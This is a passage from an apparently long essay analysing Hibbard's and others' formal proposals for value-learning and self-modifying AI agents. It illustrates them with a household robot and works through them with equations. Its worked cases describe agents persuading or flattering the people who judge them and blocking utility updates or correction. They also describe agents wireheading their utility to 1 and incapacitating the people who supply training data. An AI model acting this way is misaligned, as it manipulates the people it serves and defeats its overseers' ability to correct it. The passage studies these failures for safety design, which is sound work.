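The agent first has to learn that r exists. If the agent leaves them alone, the two visible variables usually repeat a seven-step sequence, which two true-or-false variables cannot generate alone. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the sequence usually resumes where it would have been without the interruption, so something outside the agent must be storing it. Hibbard's program tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the sequence. An agent with enough practice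 will therefore very probably learn the right model and match "not observed" to r.

With the box off, guessing r is easy because the new r is a copy of the old s, which the agent has just seen, so it scores 1 every time. (Hibbard's later book puts its accuracy at 99 per cent, but in his equations the disturbance affects only s, and r copies s afterwards.) With the box on, the agent sees only the values it chose itself, so it learns nothing about the real ones. It can calculate how the sequence should continue, but each step brings another 1 per cent chance of a disturbance that it will not see. After 100 blind steps, the probability that no disturbance has occurred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Some disturbances cancel out or leave r unaffected, so its guess is still right about two times in three. In the long run its guesses are no better than chance, and its utility falls from 1 to 0.5 per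 step.

An agent whose utility was 1 whenever it saw "true" in the first position would turn the box on instead, because it would earn about 0.5 per step with the box off and 1 per step with it on. Ring and Orseau studied this kind of agent, and Hibbard's result does not contradict theirs. His utility function depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations, so the agent can take into account that it has blinded itself.

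In Hibbard's second world, the agent can see the variable that matters but has to predict its next value. The variable holds for four steps and then takes a new random value. An agent that watches the variable predicts correctly on three steps out of four and on half of the rest, for an average of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for an agent that can't see it.

Hibbard said that these are demonstrations by example, not a proof that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. He also noted that the motive to keep observing disappears in a deterministic world. Without the 1 per cent disturbance, an agent that had learned the rules could predict r perfectly forever with the box on, and would have no reason to switch it off. He answered that our universe is random enough that continued observation always has some value. That seems right, but it gives the agent a reason to observe only things that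 affect its utility and that it cannot already predict.

A more serious limitation is that the agent cannot change s, r or v in the first world. An agent that gains from knowing the state of the world also gains from making that state easy to know. If this agent could hold r at "true", for example, it could guess "true" every time and score 1 without looking.

The household robot has this kind of power over the resident. If its specification matches the variable in its model for what she wants, it faces the same two cases as a value learner that follows Bayes' theorem. Persuading her scores 0.45 if it changes only what she says, but 0.9 if it changes what she wants. Model-based utility can protect the robot from false evidence, but it gives the robot no reason to avoid changing what the resident wants.

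### Learning happiness from faces and voices

Hibbard had encountered both problems, a faulty match and an altered person, in his early proposal to reward AI for signs of human happiness. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he rejected fixed laws for robots because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could look for loopholes. He wanted machines to feel love for all humans instead. Simple machines would learn to recognise signs of happiness, and engineers would then build this learned ability into more powerful machines as their source of reinforcement. He warned against reducing happiness to a single number, such as an average, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He preferred machines to behave like a mother who values each child and gives the most attention where it is most needed.

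Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected that a machine could satisfy the measure in easier ways. Hibbard (2003), in the mailing-list message *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quoted his argument that a euphoric drug would satisfy it, as would vast numbers of tiny mannequins. Yudkowsky later asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley-faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley-face from a human face.

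Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that telling two things apart does not settle which category they belong to. A machine may be able to distinguish a molecular smiley-face from the faces in its training pictures. But those pictures fit many definitions of "smile", some of which include the smiley-face, and nothing in the pictures shows which definition the programmers meant. He illustrated the danger with a story, which he said may not be true, about a neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It passed the researchers' tests but failed the army's, because the researchers' tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

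Hibbard was right that a powerful machine would detect the difference, but Yudkowsky's answer still holds, because detecting a difference does not give the machine a reason to act on it. This is the same matching problem, with a set of examples instead of a written description.

Yudkowsky also argued that even a perfect definition of "smile" would not be enough. A weak machine would seem to work well because it could produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. It would still be correctly recognising smiles on real human faces, but it would have corrupted the reward generator. Hibbard designed his next proposal to prevent this.

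### An agent that only observes

Hibbard's next proposal was to ask people for their judgements instead of using their facial expressions. He did not want people to write their values down as rules. He cited experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women and researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had not chosen. Many of the men readily explained why they preferred the photograph they were handed. He compared the task to machine translation, in which programs that learned from large samples of real language had done better than programs that followed linguists' rules. A machine might learn values statistically in the same way. But this approach is circular, because learning human values requires a powerful AI, which can't be made safe without those values.

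Hibbard proposed dividing the work between two agents. The first does only the first step of model-based utility. It observes people for a period that the designers choose, learns the model λ(h), reports it and stops. An accurate model must also cover how people respond to an AI's actions. The first agent is not allowed to take such actions, so many surrogate agents act in its place. Each surrogate talks with only one person and not with other surrogates, so none can model society as a whole.

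Hibbard argued that the first agent will report its model honestly. The agent scores a program by how well it explains a completed history, which the agent's report cannot change. The agent also doesn't predict what people will do with the report, so it has no basis for trying to influence them.

The argument is sound for the agent it describes, but much of the risk lies with the surrogates. Hibbard called them safe, human-level AI agents but did not explain how to make them safe. A surrogate that talks with one person every day would have many chances to manipulate that person. The surrogates also limit what the first agent can learn, because it sees how people respond to human-level machines, but its model has to predict how they will respond to a far more capable one.

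### Judging the future by present people

The second agent acts in the world and gets its utility from the people simulated in the model. In Hibbard's first version, the agent runs the model forward to a possible future, asks each simulated person there to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1, and averages the answers. Parents or guardians answer for small children. The agent can therefore rate far more futures than real people would have time to consider.

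Hibbard saw that this version has the same flaw as his 2001 proposal. The people who rate a future are part of that future, so the agent's plan may have changed them. The agent can raise their ratings by making them easier to please.

He therefore had people from an earlier date do the rating. The agent runs two copies of its model, one at the judges' date and the other at the future under consideration. A simulated link of sound and pictures lets a person in the first copy explore the second for a short time and then give a rating. The resulting utility function takes three histories:

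u(h_m, h_x, h)

- h_m is the history from which the agent learned its model.
- h_x is the history up to the date of the people who judge.
- h is the future they judge.

When the agent acts, it sets both h_m and h_x to the present. Its later actions cannot change the people who existed before those actions.

Suppose the first agent has already established that the resident wants gardening this morning. The robot can garden, which is worth 0.6, or it can persuade her to want television and turn it on. Her evening self would give the television 0.9, so a robot that consulted her evening self would persuade her, even though it knew she originally wanted gardening. Her morning self gives the television 0, so a robot that consulted her morning self would garden.

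Hibbard's formula works less well if the robot is still unsure what she wants. The formula weights the possible versions of her morning self by what the robot knows at h_x, and nothing she says later in an imagined future changes those weights. Asking her therefore adds nothing. Dewey avoided this problem by taking his weights from the completed history. Hibbard's formula could avoid it too by using, for each imagined future, the version of her morning self from which that future follows. Asking would then score 0.75 and persuading 0.45. Under the formula as Hibbard wrote it, the agent learns about values during the observing stage and through later updates, but it has no reason to seek that knowledge when it plans.

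Hibbard averaged the ratings of the people alive at the judges' date, so that the agent could not gain by creating new people who are easy to satisfy. He counted a dead person's rating as 0. If two people have ratings of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5. If the second person died and was no longer counted, the average would rise to 0.9. Counting that person's rating as 0 lowers the average to 0.45 instead, which gives the agent a reason to keep them alive. Hibbard also adjusted the average so that improvements for people with low ratings count for more. He considered the philosopher John Rawls's principle of helping the worst-off first, but rejected the strict version because one person whom nothing could satisfy would then block every improvement for everyone else.

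### Why the judges cannot stay the same forever

If the judges never changed, no one could corrupt them, but the agent would keep serving their values long after other people's values had changed. Hibbard expected people's values to change as they became richer, better educated and more intelligent. He thought it would be a catastrophe if AI systems then ran the world by our old values, and asked whether we would want our world run by the prejudices of past centuries. The model also needs updating, because the agent learns it from a limited history with limited computing power. He therefore wanted the agent to learn a new model periodically, consult people as they are at that time, and let those already on the list decide who else should join it.

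In 2012 Hibbard had been more hesitant about this, and wrote that letting the utility function change could also be risky. One risk is that the agent itself may try to prevent the change. Suppose the robot expects the resident to prefer television next year, but by her present judgement gardening next year is worth 0.6 and television 0. An update would make the robot choose television, so its present utility function gives it a reason to prevent the update.

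Hibbard called this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. He had already proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that is free to choose will not change its utility function. He therefore made the updates part of the agent's program, so that they happen regardless of their value under its current function, but the agent still has a reason to interfere with them. The two-stage design helps a little, because designers can delay the second agent until its first utility function is reasonably accurate, but Hibbard regarded his later self-modelling agent as a better solution. Updating also makes it possible again for the agent to alter its judges, since the people it consults next year will have lived with it for a year.

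### Whether simulated people can be trusted as judges

This design depends on how closely the simulated people's ratings match those of real people. Hibbard was fairly confident that they would match well, because long-married couples can predict each other's tastes and finish each other's sentences, and an AI that observed people for long enough should do at least as well. He expected averaging over many people to smooth out individual inconsistencies. He also thought the general population more trustworthy than a set of rules that a few judges would have to interpret, though he acknowledged that democracies had brought the Nazis to power and tolerated slavery.

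Hibbard also argued that the design would at least rule out the worst outcomes. He reasoned that every sane person gives human extinction nearly the lowest possible rating, so the agent's utility function will too, and the agent will not choose actions that cause it. This is plausible for disasters that a judge would recognise immediately, if the agent also predicts them correctly. The design offers less protection against changes that look harmless or even pleasant.

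Hibbard noted that the judges picture a future without living through it. They also see only a short interval at its end. A simulated resident who sees her later self spending a contented evening in front of the television may not learn that the robot spent the afternoon altering her mind. If she rates the scene by how happy her later self appears, the robot gains from altering her. Judges from the present protect people only if they see the alteration and object to it. Showing them the whole history would help, but judging would take much longer and the simulation would be harder to get right.

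Yudkowsky's point about training data also applies here. He observed that no collection of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could settle whether it was murder to switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage. The case raised moral questions that no one needed to consider when classifying the pictures. A model of how people judge familiar situations may be a poor guide to how they would judge a future with new kinds of minds or bodies. Hibbard's simulated people have some advantage over a simple classifier, because they can look around and think before they answer. But their thinking can be no better than the model, which the first agent learned from ordinary life.

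The agent's search makes errors more dangerous. Suppose a simulated judge wrongly gives the top rating to one future in a thousand, at random. An agent that compares ten plans has about a 1 per cent chance of meeting such a future, while one that compares ten thousand is almost certain to find one and will choose it because of its rating. Averaging over many judges removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors shared by the whole simulated population, which we should expect if the model has misunderstood something about people in general. Real people could check a sample of the ratings, but an ordinary sample would probably miss the futures with the highest scores, which most need checking. It would make more sense to show real people the agent's preferred plan, and the steps that lead to it, before the agent acts.

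## Agents that are able to rewrite their own utility function

Hibbard wanted his agent to consult new judges as people changed, but the agent's present utility function gives it a reason to prevent the change. Other designs share this problem. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, trace it to a 2008 argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because future versions that share a goal are more likely to achieve it. This is reassuring if the agent already has a good goal, since it won't swap that goal for an easier one, but worrying if the agent still has to learn what its goal should be.

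### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard let the agent choose two things at each step: an action, and the policy that will make the next choice. A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's choice after every history. It reflects a utility function, a discount and an environment model, so an agent that can replace its policy can replace any of these. The value of following policy π is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′), where π(h) = (a′, π′)

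v(π, ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(π, hao)

These are the usual value equations with the policy added. The optimal agent, π*, chooses the action and next policy that together have the highest value.

This arrangement had precedents. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will strictly increase its expected utility. In 2011, Orseau and Ring described an agent that runs whichever program has the highest value, but they did not specify how it breaks ties. Hibbard followed Schmidhuber in requiring a strict improvement, reasoning that an agent has no reason to spend effort on a change that improves nothing.

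Hibbard's Proposition 8.1 states that π* will never choose to replace itself. It rests on three assumptions:

- The environment has no access to the agent except through its observations and actions.
- The agent has enough computing power to calculate the values exactly.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

Suppose, for contradiction, that after some history h, π* chooses an action a′ together with a different policy, π′. Since π* keeps itself when there is a tie, this choice must be strictly better than taking a′ and keeping π*. Both values average over the same observations with the same probabilities, so π′ must be worth more than π* after at least one observation. Call the resulting history h′. The value of each policy at h′ is u(h′) plus γ times the value of what that policy chooses next. The u(h′) terms and γ cancel, so π′ must make a better choice at h′ than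 π* does. This contradicts the definition of π*, which makes the best possible choice after every history.

The terms cancel only because the same function u scores h′ under both policies. If the agent scored each future by the utility function it would have in that future, the terms could differ. A policy could then score higher because its future utility function assigned higher values, not because it made better choices. The result therefore depends on current-utility evaluation, in which the agent judges all future outcomes, including those after a self-modification, by its present utility function.

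The proposition also implies that the agent will not choose to replace its environment model. According to its present model, acting on a different model can never produce better results on average, so an agent that switched models only when its present model predicted an improvement would not learn. Hibbard's answer was that the agent must judge a model by how well it explains the history. He therefore made model learning part of the agent's definition instead of one of its choices. He considered it appropriate to judge changes to the utility function and the discount by their expected future results, and the proposition implies that the agent will not choose to change either.

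### Offering an agent an easier goal

Everitt and colleagues showed what happens when an agent evaluates self-modifications in other ways. In their model, each action also selects the agent's next policy or utility function. They compared three agents, each of which maximises an expected discounted sum of utilities:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have after that step's modification.
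- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its actions from the policy it will actually have.

Suppose the household robot serves the resident every day and, by asking her what she wants, averages a utility of 0.75 a day. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its discounted total is 0.75/(1 − 0.9) = 7.5, out of a possible 10. On the first day, a software fault lets the robot replace its utility function with "always score 1". If it did, it would have no reason to prefer any action over another, so suppose it would stand idle from the second day onwards.

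| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 7.5 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 7.5 | 7.5 | Either |
| Realistic | 7.5 | 0.75 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic robot switches because the new function scores every day 1, so it would switch even if it predicted that it would then be idle. The ignorant robot expects to keep serving the resident either way, so it is indifferent to switching. The realistic robot scores the first day 0.75 and each idle day after that 0, so it refuses to switch.

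Everitt and colleagues illustrated the hedonistic case with a chess-playing agent that enters its moves as text. A bug in the interface lets it enter a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. After that, it only needs to stop anyone from changing the function back. In the worst case, such an agent cares only about its own survival and is hard to stop. Ignorant agents are more likely to damage themselves by accident. For example, a Mars rover that does not realise its computer is part of the world may break the computer by driving into a rock.

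Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification is harmless for the realistic agent in the sense that, if its first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, then at every later step its current policy will choose an action as good, by the original utility function, as the one the first policy would have chosen. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers installing a policy that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so installing this policy has a lower expected value than keeping the first one, and an optimal agent will not install it.

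This theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that a modification affects the world and the agent's utility only by changing what the agent does later. But it does not need Hibbard's rule about ties. This is an improvement because the ignorant agent, which sees every self-modification as a tie, would never modify itself under that rule and might do anything without it. The realistic agent may still make useful changes, such as speeding up its code. Designers also don't have to add a penalty for self-modification, which would be hard to write without blocking useful changes.

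The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not changes to the information that goes into it. Everitt and colleagues noted that even a realistic chess agent might alter the chess program so that it reports high rewards without any wins. The household robot can likewise persuade the resident without changing its utility function. A realistic robot that takes her answers at face value would do so, even though it would refuse to switch its utility function to "always score 1".

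### When the goal is only an estimate

Current-utility evaluation causes a different problem if the utility function is an estimate that the designers expect to improve. Suppose the robot's current function averages over the resident's two possible wishes, giving gardening a value of 0.30 and television 0.45. After she answers, the robot's program is supposed to replace this function with one that reflects her answer.

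The realistic robot judges the replacement by its present utility function. If it allows the replacement, it will be equally likely to garden or turn on the television, for an expected value of (0.30 + 0.45)/2 = 0.375 by that function. If it disables the replacement and turns on the television whatever she says, it expects 0.45. It therefore disables the replacement, although following her answer would be worth 0.75 by her actual wishes. Everitt and colleagues likewise concluded that if learning changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that does not learn.

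A robot with a firm but mistaken belief would resist correction even more strongly. If it is certain that she wants television, it values television at 0.9 and gardening at 0, so it would judge correcting the mistake to be about as harmful as switching to "always score 1". The robot makes the same calculation whether its goal is good or bad, so designers who discover an error in the original utility function can expect resistance too.

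One solution is to make learning part of what the agent values. Under Dewey's combined function u′, following the resident's answer is worth 0.75 and ignoring it 0.45, so the robot has a reason to protect its ability to learn. But u′ includes the rule P(U | h), which determines what counts as evidence, and the robot will protect that rule even if it is wrong. If the rule treats answers the resident was persuaded to give as sincere, the robot will resist attempts to correct the rule.

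The alternative is to put updates beyond the agent's control, as Hibbard did. This can work as long as the agent cannot reach the people or machinery responsible for the updates.

Designers often make agents explore by trying some actions that seem worse than others, so that the agents don't get stuck with a mistaken model of the world. Everitt and colleagues warned that a realistic agent may also remove this exploration, because it typically lowers the agent's expected utility.

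### Small errors and distant consequences

These results assume a perfect optimiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered what happens when an agent sometimes makes slightly suboptimal choices. Their "ε-optimiser" starts with a plan whose expected discounted utility is at most ε below the best available. If it can modify itself, its expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

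min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

Discounting multiplies a loss at step t by γᵗ⁻¹ when the loss is measured from the start. The agent can therefore accept a very large loss later without exceeding its small error bound at the start.

For example, let ε be 0.01 and γ be 0.9. The household robot could install a series of policies that serve the resident properly for 63 days and do nothing from the 64th day onwards. At the start, the robot values the work lost on those idle days at 7.5 × 0.9⁶³, or about 0.0098, so this plan is within its permitted error. By day 64, however, the robot has lost all the value it could still have achieved. With heavier discounting, such as γ = 0.5, the robot could become useless after only eight days. An agent that could not modify itself, and stayed within ε of the best choice at every step, would never face a future loss greater than ε.

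Tětek and colleagues derived a worst case and did not show that typical agents deteriorate in this way. They assumed that the agent could make any modification at any time, with no operators to correct it. The deterioration doesn't matter to anyone who really cares as little about day 64 as the discount implies. But designers may discount the future only because long-term planning takes too much computation, in which case the robot's small error at the start could be a disaster for the resident.

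Errors of knowledge have a different effect. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and this limit does not grow with time. With the same numbers, the limit is 0.2 out of a possible 10. If the utility function is right but the agent's probabilities for its next observation are wrong by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65. The agent still makes the best choices by its almost correct standards, so it does not modify itself in ways that look worse by them.

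This is somewhat reassuring for a value learner whose estimate is already close. But if a robot is certain the resident wants television when she wants gardening, its utility function is wrong by 0.9. The formula then gives a limit of 18, which is more than the highest possible total, so the limit guarantees nothing. Perfect optimisation stops the mistake from growing but gives the robot no reason to correct it.

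### An agent whose memory is part of the world

Hibbard's first assumption also fails for any physical machine, because the machine stores its memory in the same world it acts on. Hibbard described an environment, constructed by Orseau and Ring, that can modify an agent's memory. In this environment, a reward-maximising agent that chooses its actions by a fixed rule always gets a reward of 0, while one that chooses at random among ten actions averages 0.1. Orseau and Ring concluded that an agent cannot always tell whether something has changed its memory.

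A value learner's memory contains its evidence about value, so someone who altered the stored history could change what the agent thinks the resident wants without touching its utility function. Hibbard suggested giving the agent a small amount of secure memory for cryptographic keys, which it could use to check the rest of its memory. The agent would then have a reason to protect the secure memory, but it would still depend on the designers having made that memory secure.

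### Self-improvement from limited evidence

An agent may also modify how it learns. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that accept a modification if they can prove it immediately increases their utility on the evidence they have. Such a modification can improve an agent's score on that evidence while making it less able to learn from future evidence, a conflict the researchers called the utility–learning tension.

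Suppose an agent learns from examples to answer yes or no for points on a line, using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 can match any set of answers for two points, and one of degree 9 can match any set for ten. If the agent can keep raising the degree without limit to improve its fit, it can eventually match any finite set of answers, even random ones. A perfect fit then no longer shows that it will answer correctly for new points.

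The VC dimension of a family of rules, a standard measure of its capacity, is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues proved that the agent can learn reliably from enough examples, whatever their source, if and only if the set of all rules it could reach through its modifications has a finite VC dimension. They assumed that the examples come independently from one fixed source.

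The agent will not necessarily cross this boundary. Wang and colleagues assumed a utility function that directly rewards extra capacity to show that the agent would keep raising its capacity without limit. With a more ordinary utility function, the danger is that nothing stops the agent from crossing the boundary.

The proposed safeguard accepts a modification only if the new version beats the old one by a set margin on separate validation data and stays within a family of rules whose capacity the designers limited in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least some minimum amount. For example, if an agent starts with a 30 per cent error rate, the lowest achievable rate is 10 per cent, and each change removes at least 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes.

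Wang and colleagues acknowledged that an agent may have a reason to weaken these tests, so something must protect them from the agent. The assumption of a fixed source is another weakness for a value learner. If the household robot learns from the resident's answers, persuading the resident changes the source. The robot could then pass both tests by becoming very good at predicting answers it had influenced.

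*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), a later position paper, extends the argument to human correction. It describes an agent that learns from both task rewards and corrections, but gradually gives the corrections less weight. The agent still performs its tasks well and still runs its learning program, but the same correction changes it less and less. The paper presents this as a hypothesis about self-modifying agents, not a theorem. The agent resembles the value learner that disables its own updates, but it might become hard to correct without ever comparing its present goal with a new one.

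### Checking a modified successor

Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent can work out how a modified version of itself will behave. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) showed that no automatic procedure can do this perfectly in general. The paper considered a "gate", a program that must always finish and either accept or reject a proposed successor. Ideally, the gate would accept every real improvement and nothing else.

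Their proof uses a simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a particular input, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the present program scores 0, and the proposed successor runs the gate on its own code, outputting 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate then either accepts a program that is no better than the present one or rejects a real improvement. A standard theorem in computability guarantees that one can write such a successor for any gate.

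Adding randomness doesn't solve the problem if the gate must still judge every proposal correctly with a probability of at least two-thirds. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome successor harder to find but doesn't eliminate it. A gate can avoid accepting bad successors if it is allowed to reject some good ones. The Gödel machine does this by requiring a proof, and Moser and colleagues showed that any such gate will miss infinitely many real improvements. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for safety. They also noted that their result is close to a classical theorem, describes only the worst case, and does not apply to a gate that consults a person.

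The difficulty disappears if the gate only has to measure what successors do within a fixed time and has a finite number of proposals to check, because it can then run every candidate and compare the scores. But a time limit can hide a gradual decline. In one construction by Moser and colleagues, a program starts by solving ten tasks correctly but too slowly to finish any within the limit. Each update makes the program fast at one task and causes it to fail another. After five updates, its measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5.

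Moser and colleagues recommended occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost tasks if the limit were long enough. Without this check, even a realistic agent could accept all five updates, although each makes it worse by the utility function it is trying to preserve.

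## Hibbard's self-modelling agent and its three tests for corrupted values

An agent with limited computing power cannot fully work out what a changed version of itself would do, so Hibbard proposed that it learn to judge such changes from experience. His self-modelling agent records how much value followed each of its past actions, including any that changed the agent itself, and uses this record to predict the value of its next action.

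Hibbard also wanted this design to solve two problems that his earlier one had left open: the agent may alter the people who judge it, and it may block scheduled changes of judge. *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014) set out the learning method without any protection against altered judges. Hibbard added the protection in a paper for a January 2015 workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, and his book contains the fullest version.

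### Why an agent cannot calculate the value of a faster computer

Evaluating the usual value equations requires searching every possible sequence of actions and observations. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, looking ten steps ahead means checking 10²⁰ sequences. The computation needed to find the best environment model also grows exponentially with the length of the history. Any real agent therefore has to approximate, and it would approximate better with more computing power.

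Suppose the household robot could buy a faster processor. To calculate what the processor is worth, the robot would have to work out what it would do with it, but it can't work that out without already having the processor. It could try to simulate its faster self slowly, but Hibbard pointed out that the rest of the world would keep changing while the simulation ran.

The equations also assume that the agent's model, senses and possible actions never change, so they cannot represent an agent that gains a new sensor or suffers damage. If going down to the cellar cut the robot's connection to its main computer for the rest of the day, a planner using these equations would assume that it could still choose freely there, and would overvalue any plan that involves the cellar. Orseau and Ring had devised a more general framework in which the environment can replace the agent with a different program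 at every step. This covers both upgrades and damage, but Hibbard noted that it gives no way to calculate how likely each replacement is.

Hibbard argued that an agent can learn the value of an upgrade without simulating the result. As an example, he cited a 2013 chess study by D. R. Ferreira, which found an approximate relationship between how many moves ahead a program searches and its Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength. Anyone who knows this relationship can estimate how well an improved program will play before building it. The AI safety researcher Benja Fallenstein similarly wrote, in a message that Hibbard (2015) quoted in his reply, that if an agent's score has risen with every hardware upgrade, even a model far too small to simulate the world can predict that another upgrade will help.

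### Learning value from the record

The agent begins by calculating past values. For each past action aᵢ, it adds up the utility of everything that happened from step i to the present step t, discounting later steps:

pvₜ(i, l, k) = Σⱼ γʲ⁻ⁱ · u(hₗ, hₖ, hⱼ) / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹)

The sum runs over j from i to t. Here u is the three-argument utility function from Hibbard's earlier design, in which simulated people from one date judge events at another. The agent learns its model from hₗ, the people who judge are those alive at the end of hₖ, and hⱼ is the history they judge. Dividing by 1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ scales up a short record to what it would be worth if it continued forever at the same average. (Hibbard also rounds the result to one of a finite set of numbers.)

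For example, suppose each step is a day, γ is 0.9, and the three days since some action scored 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6. The discounted sum is 0.6 + 0.81 + 0.486 = 1.896. Dividing by 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 gives a past value of about 7.0, out of a possible 10.

The agent next turns each past value into an observed value, ovₜ(i), and records it with the observation from that step. In the 2014 version, every action keeps the value the agent calculates for it. In the 2015 version, an action gets an observed value of 0 if it fails a test for having altered people's values. Actions taken before step m, the first step at which the agent has an accurate enough model, also get 0.

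The expanded record, h′ₜ, contains values as well as observations. The agent looks for the program λ(h′ₜ) that best explains the whole record, still giving shorter programs more weight. To explain the values, this program has to include a way to predict them from the agent's actions and circumstances. A short program will tend to use one explanation for similar events, so Hibbard expected the agent to learn about self-improvement partly by watching other agents improve.

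Finally, the agent uses the learned program to compare its possible next actions:

v(hₜa) = Σᵣ ρ(ovₜ(t+1) = r | h′ₜa) · r

For each action a, the program assigns a probability to every value r that the action might have. The agent multiplies each r by its probability, adds the results and takes the action with the highest total. If the robot's program predicts that asking the resident what she wants is equally likely to have a value of 6.0 or 9.0, the total for asking is 7.5.

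The agent doesn't search any further ahead than this, and doesn't need to, because the past values it learned from already include the later consequences of earlier actions. If its trips to the cellar were always followed by an unproductive afternoon, it can learn to avoid the cellar without knowing how its connection works. Hibbard compared the design to DeepMind's Atari player, which also learns what its actions are worth from experience.

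This method could be circular, because the agent computes its utility from its model, but the model must also explain the values the agent computed from its utility. Hibbard avoided the circle by computing utility from a model the agent learned at an earlier step. The agent's model of itself does not cause an infinite regress either, because it is only an approximation.

The agent's record of past actions can mislead it. The value of yesterday's action is calculated from only one day of results, so an action that does harm slowly will look good at first. The agent recalculates every entry at each step, which eventually corrects the mistake, but it may have repeated the action many times by then. An old entry also depends on how well the agent behaved after that action. If the agent was clumsy then, it may undervalue something it could now do well, unless it has also learned to predict its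 own improvement.

### Choosing the date of the judges

Each past value depends on k, the date of the people who judge, and on l, the date of the model. Hibbard found both obvious ways to choose these dates unsatisfactory.

One option is to use the people alive just before each action as judges, by setting both k and l to i − 1. The judges then change as humanity changes, so the agent learns to serve people as they are at the time, which is what its designers want. But Hibbard warned that this gives the agent an incentive to alter people so that they give higher ratings.

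He did not explain exactly how the incentive arises, and it is less direct than it sounds. Suppose the resident wants gardening, worth 0.6 a day, and on Monday the robot persuades her to prefer television from then on. Monday's entry is still judged by the resident as she was before the persuasion, and she gives television 0. From Tuesday, the judge is the persuaded resident, who gives television 0.9. If the robot repeats its persuasion every morning for ten days, the first entry is 0 and the other nine are 0.9 each. The total is 8.1, compared with 6.0 for a robot that had only gardened. A learned program that does not distinguish the first morning from the rest would predict that persuading people is worth more than serving them.

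The other way is to use the same judges for every entry. The agent sets l to m and k to a date k(t), which its program moves forward from time to time. An entry then can't look better than another just because its judges were easier to please, so the agent learns no connection between its actions and changes in the judges. But every value the agent calculates treats k(t) as fixed, even though its program will move k(t), so the agent may have a reason to prevent the move.

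This is the inconsistency between utility function and definition (inconsistent definition for short) that Hibbard had encountered in his earlier design. He preferred this name to "motivated value selection", Stuart Armstrong's term for one form of the problem, because it covers more cases. For example, an agent whose program maximises utility subject to a constraint has a reason to remove the constraint.

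Hibbard wrote only that the inconsistency may cause the agent to change its program, and he was right to be cautious if the agent learns from its record. Past updates moved the robot closer to what the present judge wants, so she would see them as improvements. An agent that learned only this pattern would welcome the next update too, but one that had learned how its values are calculated would know that the next update will move it away from her wishes. The agent's motive to interfere therefore grows as it understands itself better.

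*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), a report they later replaced, describes much the same dilemma. Their agent has a reward predictor, which people train with data about what they value. If the agent judges its plans by the current predictor, future data will only disrupt those plans. An agent that realises this has a reason to stop the data, for instance by incapacitating the people who provide it. It would also carry out a theft that it knows people will condemn, as long as the predictor has not yet learned that stealing is bad. If the agent instead judges its plans by the predictor that future data will produce, it may abandon the theft, but it can also gain by corrupting the data.

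### Comparing people before and after an action

Hibbard's solution is to use the people alive just before each action, but to give the action a value of 0 if it made people easier to please. To detect this, the agent asks simulated people from two dates to rate the same events:

δₜ(i−1, n) = pvₜ(i, i−1, n) − pvₜ(i, i−1, i−1)

The last term is the judgement of people at step i − 1, before the action. The term before it is the judgement of people at step n, which can be any step from i to the present. Both terms cover the same events with the same weights and come from the model of step i − 1. If δ is positive, the later people rate those events more highly than the earlier people do. Hibbard took δ as a measure of how much value came from the action's effect on people's values.

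For example, suppose the robot gardens every day, as the resident wants, but on Monday it also flatters her until she is content with less. On Monday morning she would have valued its work at 0.6 a day, which gives a past value of 6.0. After the flattery she values the same work at 0.8 a day, which gives 8.0. So δ is 2.0, and the flattery gets an observed value of 0. If the robot gardens without flattering her, δ is 0 and the action keeps its value of 6.0. Without the test, both actions would have scored 6.0, and the robot would have had no reason to choose gardening without flattery.

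The test measures changes in what people value. If the robot changes only what the resident says, an accurate simulation of her will still prefer gardening, and δ will be 0.

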